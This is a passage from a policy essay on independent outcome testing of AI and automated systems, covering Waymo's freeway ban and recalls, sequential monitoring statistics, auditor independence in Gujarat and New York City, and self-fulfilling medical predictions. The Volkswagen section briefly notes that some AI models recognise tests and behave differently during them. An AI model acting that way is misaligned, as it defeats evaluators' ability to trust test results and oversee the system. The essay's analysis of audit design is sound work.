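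The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to the public. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. After the ban, it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt of the year.

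Waymo then issued two recalls over closed freeway lanes and places where a person directs traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls reportedly covered 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed that recall (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

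All of this is consistent with the 82% figure, but a reader who knew only that figure would not have expected it. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo had too few freeway miles to analyse. Even with freeways included, the comparison would have missed the problem, because driving through a construction site without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. The danger fell mainly on road workers, a small group. To measure it, a tester would have to count how often cars encounter construction zones and how often they drive in. By the zero-failure rule, the tester would need 2,995 encounters without an incursion to show that cars drive in less than once per 1,000 encounters.

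California's order also reversed the burden of proof for freeways. Until November, Waymo could use them unless the state found a reason to stop it. Now the ban stays until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. The old rule still applies to surface streets, which seems reasonable because the evidence for them is much better.

In a second case, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing in Atlanta and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents dated from after Waymo said it had finished installing it. That is worrying but doesn't prove that the remedy failed. If the cars met five times as many school buses afterwards, incidents could rise even while the risk per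 encounter fell. To judge whether the remedy worked, NHTSA needs the number of encounters as well as the number of incidents.

### Why results expire

A test result applies only to the version, users and setting that the tester examined. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that even a flawless evaluation before release covers only one moment in a system's life.

Updates are the most obvious reason to doubt an old result. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software and several designs of car. The company defends this as common practice in road-safety research, and dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each. But if one bad release had doubled the rate of injury crashes over 10 million miles, it would have caused about seven extra crashes and changed the overall reduction by less than one percentage point. Waymo approves each new release by testing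 it against its own criteria, not by using the pooled figure, so the public depends mostly on the company's internal judgement for the newest version.

A test result can also go out of date while the software stays the same, because of drift, new users or a new setting. For example, fraudsters may learn what a benefits model looks for. A tester who waits for the next annual review may discover such changes late. Waymo's return to the freeways went wrong after little more than three months.

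Many laws nevertheless require audits at fixed intervals. In a survey of audit rules, Cen and Alur list New York City's hiring law, which requires a bias audit before first use and then every year, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Canada's rules for federal agencies combine scheduled reviews with an updated assessment when the system changes. The table shows one way a hospital could do the same for the invented sepsis alert. Most of the events in the table call for repeating only part of the original test.

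| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model or its threshold | Run old and new versions on the same records, then watch missed cases and false alarms closely for some weeks |
| The hospital changes who answers alerts | Time from alert to treatment |
| The alert goes to a new ward or hospital | The whole test, with a local baseline |
| Doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis | All earlier error rates, recalculated |
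| A patient dies after a missed alert | Similar cases, to find out whether this was an isolated error |
| None of these for a year | A random sample of recent patients |

### When repeated tests raise false alarms

Frequent testing has a statistical cost. Suppose a tester checks the sepsis alert every month, using new patients each time, and each check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

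1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Repeatedly testing a growing dataset also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten equally spaced tests, each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Cen and Alur warn that the problem gets worse when the number of audits isn't known in advance, or when the result of one audit determines whether there will be another.

If a system is presumed dangerous until it passes a test, repeating the test favours the vendor. An unsafe system with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A regulator should therefore count every attempt, including the failed ones.

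One solution is to decide in advance how many times to examine the data. A tester who plans to examine it five times can require stronger evidence each time, using a significance threshold of about 1.6% instead of 5%, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. But monitoring has no planned end, so it needs a method that stays valid however often the tester examines the data.

Such a method can work like a bet. Suppose the sepsis alert normally misses 20% of cases, and the hospital wants to know if this rises to 40%. The tester starts with a score of 1. After each patient with sepsis, the tester doubles the score if the alert missed the case and multiplies it by 0.75 if the alert caught it. As long as the alert still misses 20%, this is a fair game, because the score on average stays the same:

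0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 1

A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The same limit applies to the tester's score, so the tester can check it after every patient, for years, and raise the alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the alert misses 40% of sepsis cases from the first day, the score reaches 20 after an average of about 30 patients with sepsis.

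The method is slow to detect a fault that develops after a long period of good performance. While the alert works normally, the score tends to shrink, and after 50 patients it is typically about 0.01. If the alert then deteriorates, the score takes about 70 more patients to reach 20. Testers can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but they lose the 5% guarantee and are certain to get false alarms eventually. A hospital might well accept that for sepsis, because investigating a false alarm takes a few hours and patients may die if a real fault is missed.

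### Who has to keep watching?

Existing arrangements for continued testing differ in who does the measuring and what they measure.

| | NIST's face-recognition tests | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | A government laboratory | The provider, with help from the organisation using the system | Mainly the manufacturer |
| What they measure | Errors on stored photographs | Performance in use and serious incidents | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
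| What leads to another test | A developer submits a new algorithm | Monitoring continues, and a substantial change requires a new assessment | A significant change requires a new review, unless the regulator approved it in advance |

Since 2017, NIST has continuously tested software that compares two photographs of a face. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that the developers do not have and publishes the error rates. Because NIST gives every algorithm the same kind of test, buyers can compare a company's new version with its old one and with its rivals' algorithms. In 2019 NIST examined 189 algorithms and found that many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Because NIST publishes its results, the developers could not have kept this finding private. But the tests measure only the software's output,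 so they don't show whether a police officer checks a match before making an arrest.

The EU AI Act comes closer to measuring outcomes. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime (Article 72) and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days (Article 73). Organisations that use the systems must monitor how they work (Article 26). However, providers largely monitor themselves. These duties were originally due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most of those systems.

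In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused. The Food and Drug Administration can also approve a plan for future changes when it first reviews a device. For example, the vendor of a sepsis alert could get permission to retrain its model every year, as long as each new version catches at least 80% of cases in a specified test. Such plans largely solve the problem of software changing faster than regulators can review it. But if the test uses only stored records, a new version could pass and still lead nurses to ignore more alerts.

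Reports of harm, like the crash records of Waymo's competitors, don't show how much a system was used. If a regulator receives 40 reports about a device, it cannot tell whether harm occurred in 40 uses out of 1,000 or 40 out of a million unless somebody also reports how often doctors used it.

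## Who can test independently, and how can tests be gamed?

A test's independence depends on who picks the tester, who pays, who controls access to the data, and who decides whether to publish. Companies usually hire the testers of their AI systems and hold most of the records those testers need, so bringing in an outsider does not by itself make a test independent.

Suppose the vendor of the sepsis alert hires a university team to test it. If the vendor can pick from ten teams, it may choose the one with the mildest earlier reports. If the vendor pays the team and might hire it again next year, the team has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict. If the vendor supplies the data, it can leave out the night shifts. If it can veto publication, it can commission tests at five hospitals and release only the two best results, which gives the public a false impression even if all five tests were honest.

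*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's law for large AI developers, cites a well-known financial conflict of interest in accounting. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also working for it as a consultant.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders who assess the most advanced AI models usually see confidential information only under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that developers may bring in assessors at the stage and in the depth most likely to produce meaningful results. It also describes assessors checking how a developer carried out its own assessment. This can expose careless work, but the developer has already chosen what to examine.

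A White House accord with AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter standards, but the objection is serious because, without a definition, a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then judge them.

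### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the other rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

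Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
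3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems. The table shows the results for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant.

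| Share of readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest auditors.

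About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Duflo and colleagues attribute the reduction to fear of the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

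The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no re-checks. Auditors known to be lenient would still win customers if they were not assigned at random. Even an honest auditor could not afford to do the work if the fee were too low.

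Re-checking a small share of the work can be enough to deter cheating. If each reading has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has this chance of facing at least one:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

### How far the experiment applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other industries. But AI companies and their testers have the same conflict of interest, and a regulator could copy the main features of the new system. For the benefits agency, the regulator could assign a tester at random, pay the tester from a common fund and have a second team recheck some of the files. Suppose the tester reviews 500 fraud accusations and the second team rechecks a random 100 of them. If the tester found 4 wrong accusations among those 100 and the second team finds 15, the regulator should not rely on the tester's total for all 500.

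Outcomes are harder to re-check than chimney smoke. A college could visit a chimney ten days later and repeat the measurement, but a second team checking a year of deaths on a hospital ward can only review the records and the analysis. If the hospital has altered the records, both teams may reach the same wrong answer.

Random assignment also requires a good supply of testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified to measure the same pollutants. A team that understands hospital software may know nothing about driverless cars, so a regulator would have to assign testers at random within each speciality. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent problems in testing advanced AI.

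The plants in Gujarat had legal limits to meet and a regulator that could shut them down. An honest report is less likely to change a company's behaviour when the law sets no limit. Results are also more likely to be used when the regulator cooperates. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists the regulator's involvement from the start as one reason the findings had an influence.

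### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to help decide whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

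The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the ratios compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, the value for perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of these are men, a woman has a third of a man's chance of an interview.

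The law does not make the auditor independent in all four respects. It bars auditors with a financial stake in the company or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor and posts the summary. Access to data is also a problem, because most employers lease their tools. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that neither the employer nor the auditor can usually see the vendor's training data or how its model works. Cen and Alur note that the rules also allow employers to leave certain periods out of the data if they disclose the omission.

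The law has other gaps:

- **No limit:** an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and go on using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.
- **Few groups:** the audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy.
- **No guaranteed alternative:** a candidate can ask for a human review, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it.
- **Narrow scope:** the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

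The last gap gives employers wide discretion. Two firms can use the same tool, but a firm needs an audit only if it says it gives the score more weight than any other factor.

Wright and colleagues tested compliance about five months after the law took effect by having 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, and others may have put the report where the students could not find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

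The published results looked good, with nearly all the impact ratios above 0.8. But an employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. They conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

In a longer search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) found 116 audits in 44 reports up to November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

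Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could change the verdict on many tools. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 30 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. If all 30 were women, the tool selected 42 of 130 women, and the ratio falls to 0.65.

New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's summary of the findings, city officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of these never reached the right department. The city had relied on such complaints to find violations, although few candidates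 can know whether a tool has treated them unfairly.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research division, and that its new commissioner has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. More inspections could expose employers who ignore the law, but the law would still set no limit on bias and would still not cover older and disabled applicants.

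### Volkswagen's test-day software

Even an independent tester with full access can get a false result if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In an emissions laboratory, a car runs on rollers, so its wheels turn but nobody steers. When the software detected a test, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

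Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the deception only when regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation.

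The auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, but the laboratories that tested Volkswagens measured emissions correctly. Paying the laboratories differently or assigning them at random would not have helped, because the problem was a test that the cars' software could detect.

Some AI models can also recognise tests and behave differently during them. Tests of a simpler system can be misleading too if its operator knows when they will happen. The hospital could put its best nurses on the ward for two weeks, or the vendor could lower the alert's threshold until the testers leave.

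### Unannounced tests and routine records

A tester can make gaming harder by keeping the test date secret. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment just for that day. The colleges then re-checked readings without warning. A tester of hiring software could mix invented applications with real ones, as in paired testing, without telling the employer when. The tester can still publish the method and the pass mark beforehand, and keep only the dates and test cases secret until afterwards.

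Testers can't send invented patients with sepsis to a ward, but they can examine the records the hospital already keeps. Suppose patients waited an average of 35 minutes for antibiotics during an announced two-week test. If the pharmacy's records show an average of 70 minutes for the rest of the year, the test period was not typical. To make those records look good, staff would have to treat patients quickly all year, which is what patients need.

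Operators can game records in other ways. An agency under pressure to reduce wrong accusations could start calling some of them "voluntary repayments". The official count would fall, but claimants would lose just as much money. A tester can guard against this by asking a random sample of claimants what happened to them. Operators can also rewrite their records later, so an outside body should receive copies of the logs as staff and software create them.

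A company with accurate records can still choose which ones to use. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or the model that gives the most flattering figures. If a tool treats women fairly in only four months of the year, an audit of those four months will find nothing wrong. The tester, not the company, should therefore choose the period, preferably before seeing any results.

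### Current proposals and laws

Most recent proposals for outside testing would have testers examine AI companies' practices or the safety of their models. The table shows what testers would examine under five of these proposals and how each is meant to protect the testers' independence.

| Proposal or law | Protection of independence | What testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, January 2026 | Disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods between jobs in industry and auditing | A company's systems and its safety and security practices |
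| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse, September 2026 | Accreditation, shared funding, neutral assignment | The safety of AI models, with an emphasis on tests before release |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | A legal requirement for independent auditors | Large developers and their safety practices |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No definition of independence | Whether a company's internal safeguards work |
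| Fathom's licensed verifiers | A licence to verify | Whether a company has taken the right measures to meet public goals |

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which represents the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so a lower-level audit might miss an AI equivalent of the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests.

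These audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also propose a body that would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Who should pay is less settled, and they call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

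The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by fees that companies choose to pay. This is closer to Gujarat's new system, because a developer could no longer pick the auditor it expected to be most lenient. But a voluntary system may attract mainly the companies that expect to do well, and Gujarat combined random assignment with unannounced re-checks.

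Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits cover the developers, so they will not show whether a hospital's patients or an agency's claimants are better off because of a system built on a developer's model.

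Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, uses "outcome" in another sense. Under its proposed scheme, a public authority would set goals for safety or acceptable risk. Licensed private verifiers would then work out technical criteria and check whether a company had taken the right measures to meet those goals. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that standards based on such goals are better than rules about how to measure, because they define what counts as safe enough. But people could still come to harm even if a company took every approved measure, so somebody would also have to count the harm.

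Fathom leaves open whether there should be one verifier or several competing ones. If there were several, companies could choose the most lenient, as plants did in Gujarat, unless someone else assigned the verifier. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, which includes most of the harm that outcome testing measures.

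Auditing practices is worthwhile because it can reveal weak security before thieves steal a dangerous, unreleased model, which no count of outcomes could do. For someone whose benefits depend on a fraud model, though, Local Law 144 comes closer to what is needed than any of the five, because its audits at least measure how a tool treats different groups. But they cover only scores or selections and don't follow candidates into the job.

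The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites Local Law 144 as apparently too narrow in scope to change what employers do. The center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment has real benefits, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. It adds that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they intend and that experts disagree about which risks matter most, two problems that independence does not solve.

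### Access and legal protection for outside researchers

Official testers will not look for everything, and some of the evidence about hiring tools and welfare models has come from academics, journalists and campaigners. These outsiders choose their own questions and publish when they like. But they usually have the least access and may face legal threats from the company they investigate.

Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software have some protection. Many companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against those who act in good faith. There are also accepted ways to report a flaw, and the US Department of Justice provides legal safeguards. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that research on AI safety and trustworthiness lacks comparable protection. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called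 for a safe harbour for this research in an open letter. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that many speakers at a later workshop agreed, and also wanted evaluators to share more of their methods and terms.

A safe harbour can also protect AI companies, as NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* points out. Fathom suggests that a state could let verifiers give approved companies more legal certainty, to encourage companies to take part. That might bring more systems under outside scrutiny. But if approval made it harder to sue, someone harmed by a system that a tester had passed by mistake could lose a remedy. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes this danger of protecting companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing to depend on following established best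 practices, and to leave no gap in liability.

Even if researchers are protected from lawsuits, they can't measure outcomes without records from the hospital or agency that uses a system, and its developer may not have these. Privacy law can block access even when officials are willing to help, as it did for the journalists who examined Smart Check in Amsterdam. Researchers could send their analysis to a national statistics office rather than to the agency being tested, and the office would run it on records obtained directly from the agency's systems. Researchers would see only the totals, and the agency could not choose which cases were included.

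## What can outcome tests not show?

Even with every record from a hospital or benefits agency, an independent tester could not answer some questions about the AI system the organization uses. A better test would help with some of these questions, but others require a different tool.

| Limit | Would a better test remove it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction helps to bring about its own outcome | Yes, by comparing people's outcomes with and without the system | Nothing in principle |
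| Harm develops slowly | Mostly, if testers keep measuring for years | Regular checks of staff working without the system |
| Harm is spread across many organisations or components | Partly, with pooled data | Inspection of how the components interact |
| A published measure becomes a target | Partly, with several measures | Inspection of how staff meet the target |
| A system has new or very many uses | Partly, for common uses | Pre-release testing and incident reporting |
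| A company uses a system only internally | Seldom | Inspection and incident reporting |
| A single failure could be catastrophic | No | Pre-release testing, inspection and limits on what the system can do |
| A decision wrongs one person | No | Reasons and an appeal |
| People disagree about the goal | No | A public decision before use |
| A practice violates a right | No | Prohibition |

### Predictions that help make themselves true

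*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose that for one group of borrowers, the bank's pricing has this effect:

actual default rate = 5% + half the predicted default rate

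If the model predicts a 20% default rate, 15% of borrowers default. After the bank retrains it on the new data, the model predicts 15%, and 12.5% default. After several more rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. Its prediction is now exactly right, but half of the defaults happen only because the bank charges more than its lowest rate.

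In medicine, the same effect can make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict who will live another six months, and then treats only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

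The following invented figures show what happens to the model's score.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive after six months if the hospital treats everyone | 60 | 40 |
| Alive after six months if it treats only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 |

The model gives only two scores, a better one for slow-growing tumours and a worse one for fast-growing ones. In that case the AUC, the measure that researchers used for the sepsis alerts, is a simple average:

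AUC = (share of survivors with the better score + share of deaths with the worse score) ÷ 2

When the hospital treated everyone, the AUC was (60/100 + 60/100) ÷ 2, or 0.60. Under the new policy, it is (60/80 + 80/120) ÷ 2, or 0.71. The model appears to have improved even though 20 more patients have died.

Testers could also check calibration, which is whether predicted risks match how often the event happens. The model would fail this check at first, because it predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But if the developers retrain the model on the new deaths, it will predict 20% survival and look calibrated again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, without retraining, has made no difference to patients. Either treatment did not change, or it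 changed only where it has no effect.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In the paper's illustration, a model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Doctors offer ECMO only above 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital will not find out, because it does not offer them ECMO.

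Conversely, a helpful model can look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond in time, the patients' blood pressure never falls, and the model seems to have exaggerated the risk. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might stop using it even though it was helping patients.

A change in the AUC can be good or bad news, depending on whom doctors treated before they had the model and whom they treat now.

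| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

These results assume two types of patient in fixed proportions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would use them only to look for past harm from a model a hospital had adopted without a proper trial. For new models, they recommend a trial that randomly selects which caregivers can use the model. Such a trial would measure the 20 additional deaths directly. Performative prediction is therefore a serious problem for tests of accuracy, but a good outcome test can account for it.

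Without a trial, a hospital can do less about self-fulfilling predictions. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some of them change how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. A patient who died without ECMO might also have died with it, and the hospital's records would look the same in either case. This resembles the selective labels problem, in which nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests retraining models with less weight on outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would weaken the feedback loop, but it would also leave the model with less data to learn from.

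There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on calibration. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match events even when the predictions influence them. But such predictions can pass every calibration check and explain none of the differences between people. If a school told every pupil that they had a 50% chance of passing, and half passed partly because of how pupils and teachers reacted, the forecast would be calibrated but useless for deciding who needed help.

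### Harm that builds up slowly

Doctors who rely on AI may gradually lose skills, and a short test of doctors working with AI would miss this. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of colonoscopies, which doctors use to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found an adenoma 28.4% of the time before AI came into routine use and 22.4% of the time afterward. Changes in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the drop.

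A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
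| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. But the trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. It also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show whether the less experienced doctors would have improved more without AI.

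Whether AI erodes these skills is therefore still uncertain, but testers can find out by continuing to measure. A hospital could switch the AI off for a random sample of examinations each year and compare the results with those of doctors who had never used it. Counting cancers would take much longer, because a missed adenoma may take years to become cancerous.

### Harm spread across many organisations

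An employer that audits its own hiring software sees only its own applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) could follow applicants across employers, using data from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and pymetrics could not veto the research.

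Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of the positions with enough data. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Outcome tests can solve this part of the problem by examining each position separately.

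Repeated rejection of the same person is harder to detect. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from the software, which is more than chance would explain. Each employer's audit would have recorded only one ordinary rejection per person. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected from all of them to below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. Some of the people who received no recommendation may have been unsuitable for the jobs, and the study did not examine whether the game scores predict performance at work.

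Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Even if employers share an algorithm, an applicant whom one employer narrowly rejects may be the next employer's first choice, because the strongest candidate has already taken a job. This is a good answer to the claim that shared algorithms raise unemployment, but a weaker answer to someone whom the shared algorithm always ranks last and another algorithm might have ranked higher.

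Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, because the outcomes depend on a single ranking. The pymetrics study supports this, since one company's records covered 156 employers. Without a single source like that, a regulator would have to combine data from many vendors.

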